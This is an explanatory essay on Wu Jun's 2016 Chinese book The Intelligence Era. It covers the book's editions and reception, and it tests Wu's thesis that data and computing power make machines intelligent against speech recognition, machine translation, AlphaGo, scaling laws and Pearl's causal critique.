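# Wu Jun's 《智能时代》 (The Intelligence Era, 2016): its argument, its reception in China and its forecasts

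## Wu Jun, the book and its reception in China

《智能时代》 (*The Intelligence Era*) is a popular Chinese book about artificial intelligence by Wu Jun (吴军), a computer scientist who worked for Google and Tencent before becoming a venture investor. CITIC Press published it in August 2016 and a much-altered second edition followed in 2020. Wu argues that, with enough data and computing power, problems that used to need human intellect become problems of data, and that this change will remake every industry. He dates the new era from March 2016, when Google's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He usually uses the term "machine intelligence" (机器智能), meaning a computer's ability to do tasks that used to need human intellect, by whatever method. He uses "big data" to mean collections so large and varied that their statistical patterns can answer questions that small samples cannot.

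### Wu's career and interests

Wu studied at Tsinghua University and took his doctorate in computer science at Johns Hopkins University, specializing in speech recognition and natural language processing. The fullest account of his later career is a biography from SVIEF, a Silicon Valley forum for entrepreneurs with Wu as chairman. Its praise, including its claim that he raised Tencent's search traffic and revenue sixfold in two years, is therefore weak evidence, but the posts and dates it gives are more useful. Wu joined Google in 2002, worked on keeping spam out of search results, and wrote search algorithms for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. From 2010 to 2012 he was a vice-president at Tencent, where his responsibilities included search, maps and search advertising. He then returned to Google for two years to lead research on answering users' questions automatically.

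Wu's second career, as a writer, began with the official Google blog posts he wrote between 2006 and 2010, which explained the company's technology to Chinese readers in very simple language. The posts had more than two million followers, according to his biography on the Goodreads page for *智能时代*. He went on to write books, including 《数学之美》 (*The Beauty of Mathematics*) and 《浪潮之巅》 (*On Top of Tides*), a history of the big technology companies.

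So Wu knew part of his subject very well, having seen from the inside how statistical methods worked on an enormous scale in search, speech and language. He had no comparable experience of farming, medicine or law, all of which he makes predictions about. Even on AlphaGo he was an outsider by 2016, having left Google two years earlier. In the preface to the second edition he writes that people at Google knew before the match that the program was at least as strong as a nine dan player, the top professional rank, but he doesn't explain how he knows this.

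Wu also had a financial interest in the changes he forecast, though that doesn't make his forecasts wrong. In 2014 he co-founded Amino Capital, a venture firm that has invested in more than 90 start-ups by SVIEF's count. Such investors benefit when people believe that new technology is about to overturn old industries. SVIEF also lists him as a director of his publisher, CITIC Press, but gives no date, so he may have joined the board after the book came out.

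### Rules, models and training

Much of the book depends on a contrast between two ways of getting a machine to do something clever. An invented example based on Wu's former work illustrates the difference.

In rule-based AI, people write down the knowledge and the logic, and the machine follows them. For example, an engineer might try to keep spam out of a search engine by rejecting any page that uses the same word more than fifty times. Spammers would then use it forty-nine times, and the engineer would have to add another rule, then an exception for dictionaries, then an exception to that exception. Wu mocks this approach as the "bird-flight school" (鸟飞派), after the people who tried to fly by copying birds.

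With the data-driven method, the engineer starts from examples instead: several thousand pages that people have already sorted into spam and honest. Each page becomes a few numbers, say *x*₁ for how often it repeats a word and *x*₂ for how many known spam sites link to it. A model is a formula that turns those numbers into an answer. A very simple one would be

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

with any page that scores above zero counting as spam. Nobody picks *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* by hand. The computer begins with arbitrary values, runs the formula over the examples, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, shifts the values slightly in whichever direction shrinks the error, and does this again and again. That process is training. Everything this model has "learned" about spam sits in three numbers. A serious model has millions of them or far more, which is why computing power,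 the amount of calculation available to fit and run it, matters so much.

The same method works for a wide range of tasks. *Mastering Digital Life* (*掌握數位生活*), a Taiwanese collection of popular science articles, describes a computer that learns to tell the lung X-rays of healthy people from those of cancer patients, and another that predicts a company's share price from twenty years of its accounts and prices. According to the book, AlphaGo learned to choose moves from past games between humans and from games it played against itself. No programmer has to describe what a tumour looks like, but someone has to know which patients had cancer, and the model has no basis for judging a new case that is unlike all of its examples. That last limitation is a particular concern when predicting share prices.

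### The two editions

Wu says in the preface that the core of the book comes from lecture notes for courses he gave at business schools and at Hundun University (混沌大学), which despite its name is a private company that teaches business people. He says he added many cases and a good deal of history when he turned the notes into chapters.

The first edition has 374 pages and seven chapters. It starts with data as the foundation of civilisation, then covers machine intelligence, a "revolution in thinking", what big data does for business, and technical obstacles, and ends with the industries and society of the future. The second edition has nine chapters in four parts. One new chapter covers deep learning (training models with many layers of calculation) and Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. The other, "Towards super-intelligence", covers the internet of things, 5G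 mobile networks and blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger. In it, Wu describes society as a single organism with AI as its brain, the internet of things as its nervous system and 5G as its peripheral nerves.

CITIC says Wu changed or added more than 60% of the text for the 2020 edition. This matters for scoring his predictions because readers today most likely have that edition, and a passage in it about 5G is not evidence of foresight in 2016. Wu left some things unchanged, and the preface, dated January 2020, is still mostly about AlphaGo's match, which was four years old by then.

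A Taiwanese edition in traditional characters is titled *超級智能時代* (*The Super-Intelligence Era*). Only one record gives its publication date, 16 November 2016. If that date is right, the text is that of the first edition, even though the title resembles that of the 2020 chapter. The packaging is much more lurid than on the mainland. According to the subtitle, the top 2% of people will control the world and the other 98% face elimination. The publisher's description also claims that Tesla employs only IT staff and never any production-line workers, although thousands of people were then building its cars in California.

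### AI books in China after AlphaGo

Wu's book was well timed. The media anthropologist de Seta reports in *CHINA.AI* (2020) that more than 280 million people in China watched livestreams of the AlphaGo match, and quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee's recollection that the country "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" overnight. In 2017 the government published a plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. De Seta does not share the excitement and likens it to earlier enthusiasms for Web 2.0 and big data. The comparison fits Wu's book well, since it uses big data, the slogan of the previous wave, to explain the rise of AI.

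Other writers had announced an age of intelligent machines before Wu did. *图书推介* (2016), a page of book notices in the magazine 科技导报 (*Science & Technology Review*), lists 《智能爆炸》 (*Intelligence Explosion*) by Wang Hanhua, Liu Xingliang and Zhang Xiaoping, which came out in October 2015, before the AlphaGo match. They predicted that machines would become more like people and people more like machines. A Chinese translation of a book by the American entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan appeared in April 2016 as 《人工智能时代》 (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*). In a review of it for the same magazine, *人工智能时代来临，拥抱还是拒绝*, 刘志远 (Liu Zhiyuan, 2016) wrote that AlphaGo's victory had astonished and alarmed many people. In his preface, Wu calls such alarm needless because computer scientists write the programs. He writes that machines will not control people, but that the people who make the machines can.

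Technology executives published their own books on AI the following year. Xing (2017) covered them for the newspaper China Daily in *Shaping a smart world*. Lee and Wang Yonggang, a former Google engineer, published *Artificial Intelligence* in May. That month, Lee told graduates at Columbia University that AI would upend every financial company within ten years. Robin Li (李彦宏), the founder of the search company Baidu, was also urging people to embrace the AI era. According to the publisher's description on Goodreads, he argues in *智能革命* (*The Intelligence Revolution*) that people had to adapt to machines in earlier technological revolutions, but machines will now learn to adapt to people.

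These authors all came from search companies. Wu and Wang had worked at Google, Lee had run Google's business in China, and Li had built its Chinese rival, Baidu. Learning from masses of data had succeeded earliest and most visibly in search, so it is not surprising that they expected it to succeed everywhere else. Lee and Li also had a commercial interest in promoting AI, since Lee's firm, Sinovation Ventures, was investing heavily in AI companies and AI was central to Baidu's plans. Wu's book came out about nine months before Lee and Wang's. It is unclear whether any of these books reached China's top leaders. The AI titles that observers spotted on Xi Jinping's shelves during his New Year speech in 2018 were by two foreigners, Pedro Domingos and Brett King.

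### Endorsements, sales and reviews

Most of the praise in circulation comes from people with some connection to the book. The second edition has two forewords. One is by Wu Hequan (邬贺铨), a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who has described the book as a history of modern technology, a work of popular science and a textbook for innovators. The other is by Li Shanyou (李善友), who founded Hundun University, where Wu Jun gave the lectures. In the preface, Wu Jun thanks Li's co-founder for helping to get the book published. CITIC advertises forewords and recommendations from four people, including Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, and the big-data writer Xu Zipei, but the table of contents lists no foreword by Lei or Xu.

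The most enthusiastic endorsement came from Luo Zhenyu (罗振宇), the host of a very popular talk show about books and ideas. Luo told his audience to buy the book at once and ranked it with Kevin Kelly's *The Inevitable*. He thought Wu's book was more useful in practice because it tells readers how to take part in the future that Kelly only describes. Luo's company sells books and audio courses, and it later sold courses by Wu.

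CITIC claims that the first edition sold a million copies, but elsewhere the same advertising says it had a million readers, and no independent count supports either figure. The advertising also calls Wu a winner of the Wenjin prize, the National Library of China's book award, but this describes the author and is not evidence that 《智能时代》 won it. SVIEF credits Wu with five award-winning books but lists six, including this one. Another Chinese AI book of the period, Nick Zhang's history of the field, did make the Wenjin list, as a recommended title in 2018.

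Ordinary readers seem to have liked the book. By March 2026 it had 54 ratings on Goodreads: 18 of five stars, 29 of four, six of three and one of two, for an average of about 4.2. The Taiwanese edition had four ratings, all four or five stars. These numbers are tiny beside a million copies, and few mainland readers use Goodreads, so they show only that the people who rated the book generally liked it.

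In a written review from October 2020, one reader called it the most enlightening book they had found on how big data changes society, but said technology investors could skip it because they already knew it all. Another, in November 2021, had expected something academic and enjoyed the many examples. An English-language reviewer of *超級智能時代* wrote in August 2018 that the market was "already flooded" with books on AI and disruption, but that Wu's stood out for its long historical view, which treats AI as the latest stage in an old effort to predict the world. His originality does seem to lie there, since the parts are mostly borrowed. *吴军《智能时代》序言汉译英练习*, a translation exercise by the blogger howard2005 (2021), gives an English version of one foreword, which presents data-intensive science as the fourth stage of research after experiment, theory and simulation. That scheme comes from the American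 computer scientist Jim Gray. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier had already made the case for correlation over causation in *Big Data* (2013).

The most searching criticism comes from a Goodreads reader called Cheng, who reviewed the book in September 2021. Cheng's copy covered 5G and blockchain, so it was evidently the second edition. Cheng admired 《浪潮之巅》, which gives the complaints some weight. The footnotes refer readers to Wu's other books so often that Cheng was reminded of a barber who keeps pushing a membership card. Cheng also found the prose loose, like a written-down lecture, but granted that this makes the book easy for beginners and that Wu exaggerates AI less than the media do. On privacy, Cheng thought Wu gave up too soon by declaring it finished and the law too slow to save it. China had passed a general law on personal data the month before the review. Cheng found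 the advice to join the 2%, the few who get into a technological revolution early and profit from it, cold-hearted, and saw it as a way to sell books and courses by making people anxious.

Wu holds that big data can be complete, meaning that it covers practically every case that will come up, and he says Google's driverless cars work largely because road conditions were recorded in advance. Cheng objects that data can never be complete, and that a machine relying on remembered data would be worse than stupid. The spam filter and the X-ray model have the same weakness, but here it raises doubt about Wu's whole thesis.

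### Wu in 2026

Books in the genre that Wu helped to start are still appearing. In August 2026, *靠什么赢在AI时代* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper 人民日报, covered a new book by Kai-Fu Lee on what AI offers chief executives, organisations and individuals. The article begins with a puzzle that had not arisen in 2016: AI keeps shocking the public, yet people do not seem to have seen it transform society.

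Wu is still in demand as a speaker. On 11 July 2026 he lectured to about 300 people at the provincial library in Hainan, the island that China is developing as a free-trade port, on what AI could do for the port. The account in 新华网's *中国移动全球通大讲堂海南开讲 《浪潮之巅》作者吴军解码人工智能时代发展之机* (2026) is glowing, which is unsurprising because the state news agency Xinhua organised the event with the phone company China Mobile, under the guidance of the province's propaganda department. Members of the audience asked about the port's AI industry, and Wu talked about putting the technology to use, training people and building platforms for trading data. One listener was impressed by his account of what large models can and cannot do. Another, who had been following the question of whether AI will replace people, came away thinking it was better to ask how to use AI to improve oneself, which is close to the advice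 Wu was giving ten years earlier. Xinhua introduced him in both the headline and the text as the author of 《浪潮之巅》, not of 《智能时代》.

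## Wu's argument that data and computing power make machines intelligent

Wu's thesis is that a machine can do work that used to need human intellect without thinking like a person. It needs enough examples, a model to fit to them, and computers fast enough to do the fitting. In the second edition, going by its table of contents and chapter summaries, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Data hold information about the world, and statistics and mathematical models can get it out.
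2. Researchers who tried to write human reasoning into machines as rules failed at hard problems such as speech and translation. Those who used statistics succeeded.
3. With enough data, a problem of intelligence therefore becomes a problem of data.
4. Data, models and hardware are now all good enough for this to work in practice.
5. Much of the world is too uncertain for exact laws. Where nobody can establish causes, correlations can to some extent do the same job.

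Wu concludes that machines can take over intellectual tasks in any field that produces enough data, and so will remake one industry after another.

This claim is about what machines can do, not what goes on inside them, so Wu isn't refuted by the objection that a translation program doesn't really understand Arabic. He could agree and still point out that the program translates it. His claim that enough data will turn *any* problem of intelligence into a problem of data needs the most support, and much of the support he gives is historical.

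### Dartmouth and the birds

Wu begins his history with a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester had proposed the year before. McCarthy wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation and, according to a 2026 textbook from 清华大学出版社 (Tsinghua University Press), used the new term "artificial intelligence" to make the proposal more attractive. In lecture slides from Zhejiang University, Chen Jingyuan (2023) quotes the proposal's conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

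If that is true, the obvious plan is to write the descriptions down. In the 1980s this approach led to a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Jiang Mianheng (2020) recalls in the newspaper 文汇报 that Japan's government was the most ambitious and planned to spend $850 million over about ten years on a "fifth-generation computer". The project ended in 1992 without producing the intelligent machines its planners had hoped for.

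Wu calls the rule-writers the "bird-flight school", a label drawn from a comparison with aviation. He argues that artificial intelligence is not a cleverer person, just as an aeroplane is not a bird that flies higher. Qu Qiulin and Wang Jinjun (2016), in *Human flight inspired by the aerodynamics of bird flight*, agree that the early imitators failed because they blindly copied the shape and motion of wings. But they add that birds later inspired many real improvements, including low-speed wing sections, slender streamlined bodies and tailplanes. The imitators had lacked aerodynamics, a theory of why wings produce lift. The comparison therefore supports the claim that engineers needn't copy nature, but it is rather weak evidence that they can do without explanations.

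The division between an age of rules and an age of data is also too neat. McCarthy invited Arthur Samuel of IBM to Dartmouth to present a program that played checkers, according to *从AlphaGo到平行智能* (2016), an essay in the magazine 科技导报. Samuel introduced the term "machine learning" in a 1959 article about checkers. Researchers were thus trying to make machines learn from the beginning, with tiny computers and very little data. That arguably supports Wu's argument, since it suggests that they already had the idea but lacked the data and computing power. In the preface to the second edition, Wu wrongly calls Minsky, who died in January 2016, the last surviving member of the ten Dartmouth scientists. Minsky was the last survivor of the four proposers, but Trenchard More, another of the ten, lived until 2019.

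### Jelinek's speech recognition at IBM

The hero of Wu's history is Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist who joined IBM in 1972 and came to run its speech recognition group. Jelinek later founded a laboratory at Johns Hopkins, where Wu knew him, and Wu told his story in a June 2006 post on Google's Chinese blog. Wu writes that earlier researchers had treated speech recognition as a problem of artificial intelligence and pattern matching, while Jelinek treated it as one of communication. In this view, a speaker has a sentence in mind, the voice and the microphone turn it into a noisy signal, and the receiver has to work out which sentence was most likely sent.

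In symbols, if *A* is the recorded sound, the computer looks for the word sequence *W* that makes

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

as large as possible. P(*A* | *W*) is the probability of hearing that sound if someone says those words, and it comes from an acoustic model. P(*W*) is the probability that anyone would say those words at all, and it comes from a language model. "Heavy rain" and "heavy reign" sound identical, so the acoustic model can't choose between them. The language model can, because people hardly ever say "heavy reign".

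Wu explained how to build a language model in a post of April 2006. The exact probability of a sentence depends on every word given all the words before it, which is far too much to calculate. The usual shortcut is to assume that each word depends only on the one before. Then

P(rain | heavy) = (times "heavy rain" occurs) ÷ (times "heavy" occurs)

and the computer only has to count. If "heavy" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "rain" follows it 80 times, the answer is 0.08. No one has to tell the machine what rain is, or that "heavy" is an adjective.

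This simple method also explains why Wu cares so much about the quantity of data. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million possible pairs and, if each word depends on the previous two, eight trillion possible triples. In a small collection of text, nearly all of these combinations have a count of zero, including perfectly good phrases. A larger collection contains more of those phrases, and bigger computers can store and search the results.

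Lalit Bahl, Jelinek and Robert Mercer gave IBM's results in a 1983 paper, *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition*. The system got fewer than one word in a hundred wrong on sentences from an artificial language of 250 words. On a harder task, which used real sentences from laser patents limited to a vocabulary of 1,000 words, it got about nine in a hundred wrong. The speaker read the sentences in a quiet room, and the researchers had trained the system on the same person's voice.

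Those results were impressive, but more modest than the ones Wu describes in 《数学之美》, his earlier book on mathematics. There he credits Jelinek's approach with raising accuracy from 70% to 90% while the vocabulary grew from hundreds of words to tens of thousands. IBM reached 20,000 words only in the mid-1980s, with a system that required the speaker to pause between words. Wu also gives Jelinek's group most of the credit for an idea that James Baker was developing independently at Carnegie Mellon University about the same time. Baker and his wife Janet, whom Wu mentions as members of Jelinek's team, later founded the speech company Dragon.

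Wu repeats Jelinek's joke that his error rate fell by a percentage point every time he fired a linguist. The joke is weak evidence, but it expresses the claim that expert knowledge of language was a hindrance.

### Google's win in the 2005 translation test

Machine translation is a better test of the argument because the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a public competition and published the scores. Google first entered in 2005, with a system by Franz Och. Och described the older approach in an interview for Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011). It involved writing dictionaries, then rules for choosing among a word's translations, then more rules for word endings and sentence structure. Och explained in *The machines do the translating* (2005) that Google's computer learned a statistical model from documents paired with their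 translations. He also mentioned how easily the team could run experiments on huge data sets with Google's computers.

The competitors had to translate 100 news articles from Arabic into English and another 100 from Chinese. NIST compared each result with four human translations using BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 that goes up as the machine's text shares more word sequences with the human ones. In one track, all the teams had to draw on the same pool of training data. In the other, they could use anything publicly available before December 2004. NIST (2005) published these scores, among others:

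| System and data track | Arabic to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Google, shared pool | 0.5131 | 0.3531 |
| Google, any public data | 0.5137 | 0.3516 |
| University of Southern California (ISI), shared pool | 0.4657 | 0.3073 |
| IBM, shared pool | 0.4646 | 0.2571 |
| Systran, shared pool | 0.1079 | 0.1471 |

Wu wrote in the April 2006 post that Google's system was the best in the world and far ahead of every rule-based one. The scores support his claim for Systran, then the best-known maker of rule-based translators, but they may overstate the gap. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn showed that Systran's rule-based translations can score much lower on BLEU than with human judges, partly because a good translation may use different words from the reference.

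The result gives less support to the idea that *more data* wins. Google had a clear lead even when every team used the same data, and being allowed to use other public data barely changed its score, which fell slightly in Chinese. Two Chinese institutes that entered only the unrestricted track scored 0.1293 and 0.0797, far below many teams that were limited to the shared data. The runner-up, the institute where Och had worked before joining Google, also used statistics. So the 2005 test is good evidence for learning from examples, and suggests that Google's methods and computers gave it an edge over other teams that did so.

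Two years later, Thorsten Brants, Och and colleagues at Google found better evidence that more data improves translation. They trained language models on up to two trillion words, and translation scores kept rising as they added text, although each doubling of web text brought only a small gain.

### Deep Blue and the three ingredients

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. Wu argued in an August 2007 blog post that Deep Blue won because its performance had risen tenfold in the six months since it lost to Kasparov, while a human player could hardly improve in that time. The matches were actually fifteen months apart, and IBM's engineers reported that the number of positions the machine examined each second had roughly doubled. Wu's general point still holds, and in the preface to the second edition he states as a law that computing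 power grows exponentially and human intellect linearly at best, so machines were bound to overtake people at every board game eventually.

Deep Blue does not fit easily with the rest of his argument, however, because it beat the best player in the world using rules written by people and enormous computing power. Its designers built in about 8,000 features of a chess position, such as the safety of the king, and chose many of the weights by hand. The machine searched up to 200 million positions a second.

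Wu says machine intelligence is built from data, a mathematical model and hardware. A chess program could work with little data because the rules of chess are exact and a computer can search many moves ahead. Speech recognition has no comparable set of rules, and people can't write down everything that distinguishes one word from another.

In the chapter he added in 2020, Wu credits Moore's law with making processors more than 100 million times as powerful over half a century, a doubling about every 23 months. The model comes from deep learning. In the simple spam filter described earlier, an engineer had to decide which numbers to calculate from each page. A deep model has many layers, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs, and training adjusts all the layers together. The early layers can therefore learn what to measure, so people don't have to specify it by hand. But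 more layers mean more values to adjust, which takes more examples and far more calculation.

In Wu's account, data, computing power and algorithms are not equally scarce. He writes that AlphaGo's algorithms were decades old and that Google's contribution was to run them in parallel on tens of thousands of servers or more. But he attributes AI's success to a balance of all three rather than to data alone, and warns that Moore's law is approaching its limits while data keep accumulating. His forecasts therefore depend on engineers finding another source of cheap computing.

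### Entropy, and correlation in place of cause

After this engineering argument, Wu argues that people also need a new way of thinking about the world. He associates the industrial revolution with "mechanical thinking", the belief that events follow a few exact laws and that anyone who knows the laws can work out the rest. According to the English-language reviewer of the Taiwanese edition on Goodreads, the alternative is to work with probabilities, which is more practical because most events are too complex to work out from exact laws.

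Wu calls entropy "a new world view". Shannon, one of the Dartmouth proposers, had introduced it in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes of an event have probabilities *p*, then

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where Σ means adding up the terms for all the outcomes. The answer is in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero, and for two possible outcomes entropy is highest when they are equally likely.

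The weather makes a convenient example, though it isn't Wu's. Suppose it rains on half of all days. With nothing else to go on, the uncertainty about tomorrow is

H = −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit.

Now suppose someone has a barometer that is right 90% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. After reading it, they can give one outcome a probability of 90% and the other 10%, which leaves

H = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bit.

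The barometer has supplied about 0.53 bit of information. Its owner can use it without knowing anything about air pressure or why it rains, because a record of past readings and weather is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella. This is what Wu means by correlation standing in for cause.

By the same arithmetic, a second barometer that always agrees with the first removes no further uncertainty, and neither do a thousand of them. If the owner instead adds a different instrument that is also right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the barometer's, the remaining uncertainty falls on average from 0.47 to about 0.26 bit. When the two agree, the chance that they are right rises to almost 99%, and when they disagree, the owner is back at 50%. Variety therefore matters as well as volume, and a definition of big data that mentions only size would be inadequate.

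Without knowing more, the barometer's owner can't cope with new conditions or change the outcome. If the owner carries the barometer 300 metres up a mountain, the reading will drop about as much as it would in a deep storm, even under a clear sky. Someone who relies on old readings and doesn't understand air pressure will mistake this for a sign of bad weather. Pushing the needle round to "fair" won't stop the rain, either. A doctor choosing a treatment or a shop setting a price is trying to change something, and they may not be able to predict the result from a correlation in old records. They can run a randomised experiment, as internet companies constantly do, but then they are collecting data to find out about cause.

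Wu's wording allows for this. In the chapter summary, he limits the claim to cases where people cannot determine causes, and writes that correlation replaces them only "to some extent". With those qualifications, he is right about many useful predictions. Readers who ignore them may wrongly take him to mean that explanations are obsolete.

### AlphaGo

Wu treats AlphaGo as the point at which these developments combined. Before the match in March 2016, Lee Sedol expected to win 5–0, and many others doubted the program because it had recently beaten only Fan Hui, a low-ranked (two-dan) professional. AlphaGo won the first three games, Lee won the fourth after finding a weakness in its play, and AlphaGo won the fifth, for a final score of 4–1.

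Wu's preface includes an unusually specific description of the system. DeepMind, the Google-owned company that built AlphaGo, had already published its own account in Nature in January 2016, in a paper by David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues. The two compare as follows:

| | Wu's preface | The Nature paper |
|---|---|---|
| Human games used | Several hundred thousand | About 160,000, from an online Go server |
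| Games against itself | Ten million or more | About 30 million to train the evaluation of positions, after roughly 1.3 million against earlier versions |
| Training hardware | More than 10,000 servers | 50 graphics processors per training stage, for up to three weeks |
| Hardware during play | Over 1,000 processor cores and over 100 graphics processors | 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors in the main version that ran on many machines |
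| Hand-written rules in the evaluation | None | Learned weights, but some hand-designed inputs |

Most of Wu's figures are roughly right, but his figure for the training hardware is not, unless he is counting the machines that generated the self-play games. He gives no source. The hardware he lists for the match closely resembles that of the main version in DeepMind's paper, but DeepMind wrote the paper before the match. It later disclosed that the system that played Lee used 48 of Google's own AI chips.

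DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's "policy network" on the human games to predict an expert's next move, which it did correctly 57% of the time, and then improved it through self-play. DeepMind also trained a separate "value network" to estimate the chance of winning from any position. During a game, Monte Carlo tree search explored possible continuations, using the policy network to concentrate on promising moves. It scored each position it reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast simulated game played to the end. After many thousands of these explorations, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most often.

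Wu leaves out the policy network and credits the search algorithm with narrowing down the options, which understates what the program had learned. The omission also makes Lee's win harder to understand. By DeepMind's account, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing his decisive move in the fourth game at about one in 10,000, so it was hardly prepared for it. Wu is nearly right that the evaluation contained no hand-written rules. Unlike the designers of the chess program Deep Blue, DeepMind did not assign point values to particular shapes. But it gave its networks some ready-made Go concepts, such as how many empty points surround a group of stones, and the fast simulated games relied on small patterns that people had selected.

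Wu also exaggerates the age of the methods. Neural networks and game-tree search go back decades, but Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search only in 2006. Wu says Go is six to nine orders of magnitude harder than chess, but he can't mean the number of possible games, which differs by more than 200 orders of magnitude. That estimate uses the Nature paper's typical figures of about 250 legal moves a turn for 150 turns in Go, and 35 for 80 turns in chess. No conceivable increase in computing power could have made up that difference. Wu recognises this when he explains that AlphaGo succeeded by searching selectively. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Better algorithms therefore deserve more credit than Wu's remark about decades-old methods gives them.

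Wu doesn't mention that DeepMind used computing power to produce data it lacked, though this bears on his thesis. When DeepMind trained the value network on the human games alone, the network largely memorised who had won them and did much worse on games it hadn't seen. The 160,000 games were too few, or too repetitive. DeepMind solved the problem by having the program generate 30 million new games and taking a single position from each. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all.

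That was possible because Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a computer can play a game to the end and determine the result with certainty. Wu moves quickly from the match to medical diagnosis, driving and news writing, arguing that the same general methods had already worked in speech, translation and image recognition. Those successes support his argument, but a hospital can't generate 30 million new cases through self-play and has to rely on the records it can get.

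## How far later AI supports the argument

### Data or algorithms

In the preface to the second edition, Wu credits AlphaGo's "intelligence" to human games, but DeepMind had already shown that AlphaGo did not need them. In October 2017, more than two years before the preface's date, it published AlphaGo Zero, which began with the rules of Go and random moves. The program played against itself, using a tree search to choose each move. DeepMind then trained the program's neural network to prefer the moves that the search had chosen and to predict the winner. As the network improved, so did the searches, which gave it better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

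DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

Wu could answer that the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played against itself are still data, and that producing them took a lot of computing. That defends his claim that machines learn from examples, but not his emphasis on collecting records from the world, which AlphaGo Zero didn't need.

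Language models fit his argument much better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how a model's errors in predicting text change with its size, its training data and the computing spent on it. The errors fell along smooth curves as each of these grew, while details such as the number of layers mattered little. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one:

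L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text. N is the number of values that training adjusts, and D is the number of fragments the model trains on. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people's writing is never wholly predictable.

DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion values and was trained on 300 billion fragments of text. Hoffmann's team used about the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion values, on 1.4 trillion fragments. By the formula, Chinchilla should perform better, because its smaller size adds about 0.03 to the loss while the extra text removes about 0.09. It did perform better on nearly every test the team tried, which is strong, direct evidence for Wu's claim that data matter.

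Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and both now give algorithms much more of the credit for AI's progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed the loss of Anthropic's models since 2023. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in what models can do, so the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to ability. McCandlish said the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold at which California's law on frontier AI begins to apply. The disclosure makes Anthropic look efficient, but according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish conceded that it would help competitors, and he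 backed a lower threshold that he expected to affect Anthropic more than most.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 216 servers today would need only one server three years from now.

There are good replies on Wu's behalf. In an estimate like this, "algorithmic" covers anything that gets the same ability from less computing, including better-chosen training text. Algorithms and scale are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, one design saves a tenth of the computing at a small scale and makes training four times as efficient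 at 100,000 times that scale. It is unclear whether the credit should go to the design or to the computing that made it worthwhile. Kaplan also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data.

A proper answer would require training both old and new algorithms on both old and new data, at several scales. Only the large laboratories could afford that, and they mostly keep such results secret. On present evidence, Wu named the right ingredients but undervalued algorithms.

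Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, published a different view in the same year as Wu's book. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) agreed that people can't write down everything a machine needs to know. His example was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to enter human common sense by hand, which he says was in decline by the end of the 1990s. But he also thought deep models were hard to explain and didn't generalise well, and he wanted "AI 2.0" to combine learning from data with guidance from existing knowledge. Language models have since become far more general than he expected, mostly by learning from more text. His criticism that deep models are hard to explain has held up better. Pan also thought machines were unlikely to surpass general human intelligence within 60 years. Ten years later, that forecast looks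 much less safe.

### Correlation or cause

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on probability and cause, has spent decades arguing that data alone can't answer certain questions. The barometer that is right 90% of the time makes his objection easy to state. On an ordinary day,

P(rain | needle at "fair") = 0.1.

Now someone opens the case and pushes the needle to "fair" by hand. Pearl writes this with a "do", to separate doing something from seeing it:

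P(rain | do(needle at "fair")) = 0.5.

Air pressure normally moves the barometer's needle and also affects the weather. When someone sets the needle by hand, air pressure still affects the weather but no longer determines the needle's position. That position is then no longer evidence about the weather, so the chance of rain is back at half.

Everyone knows that a barometer's needle doesn't control the weather, but Pearl's point is that nobody learned this from the log of readings. The log would be the same if the needle did control the weather, and a million more days of readings wouldn't distinguish the two possibilities. To do that, someone has to push the needle or bring in knowledge of how barometers work.

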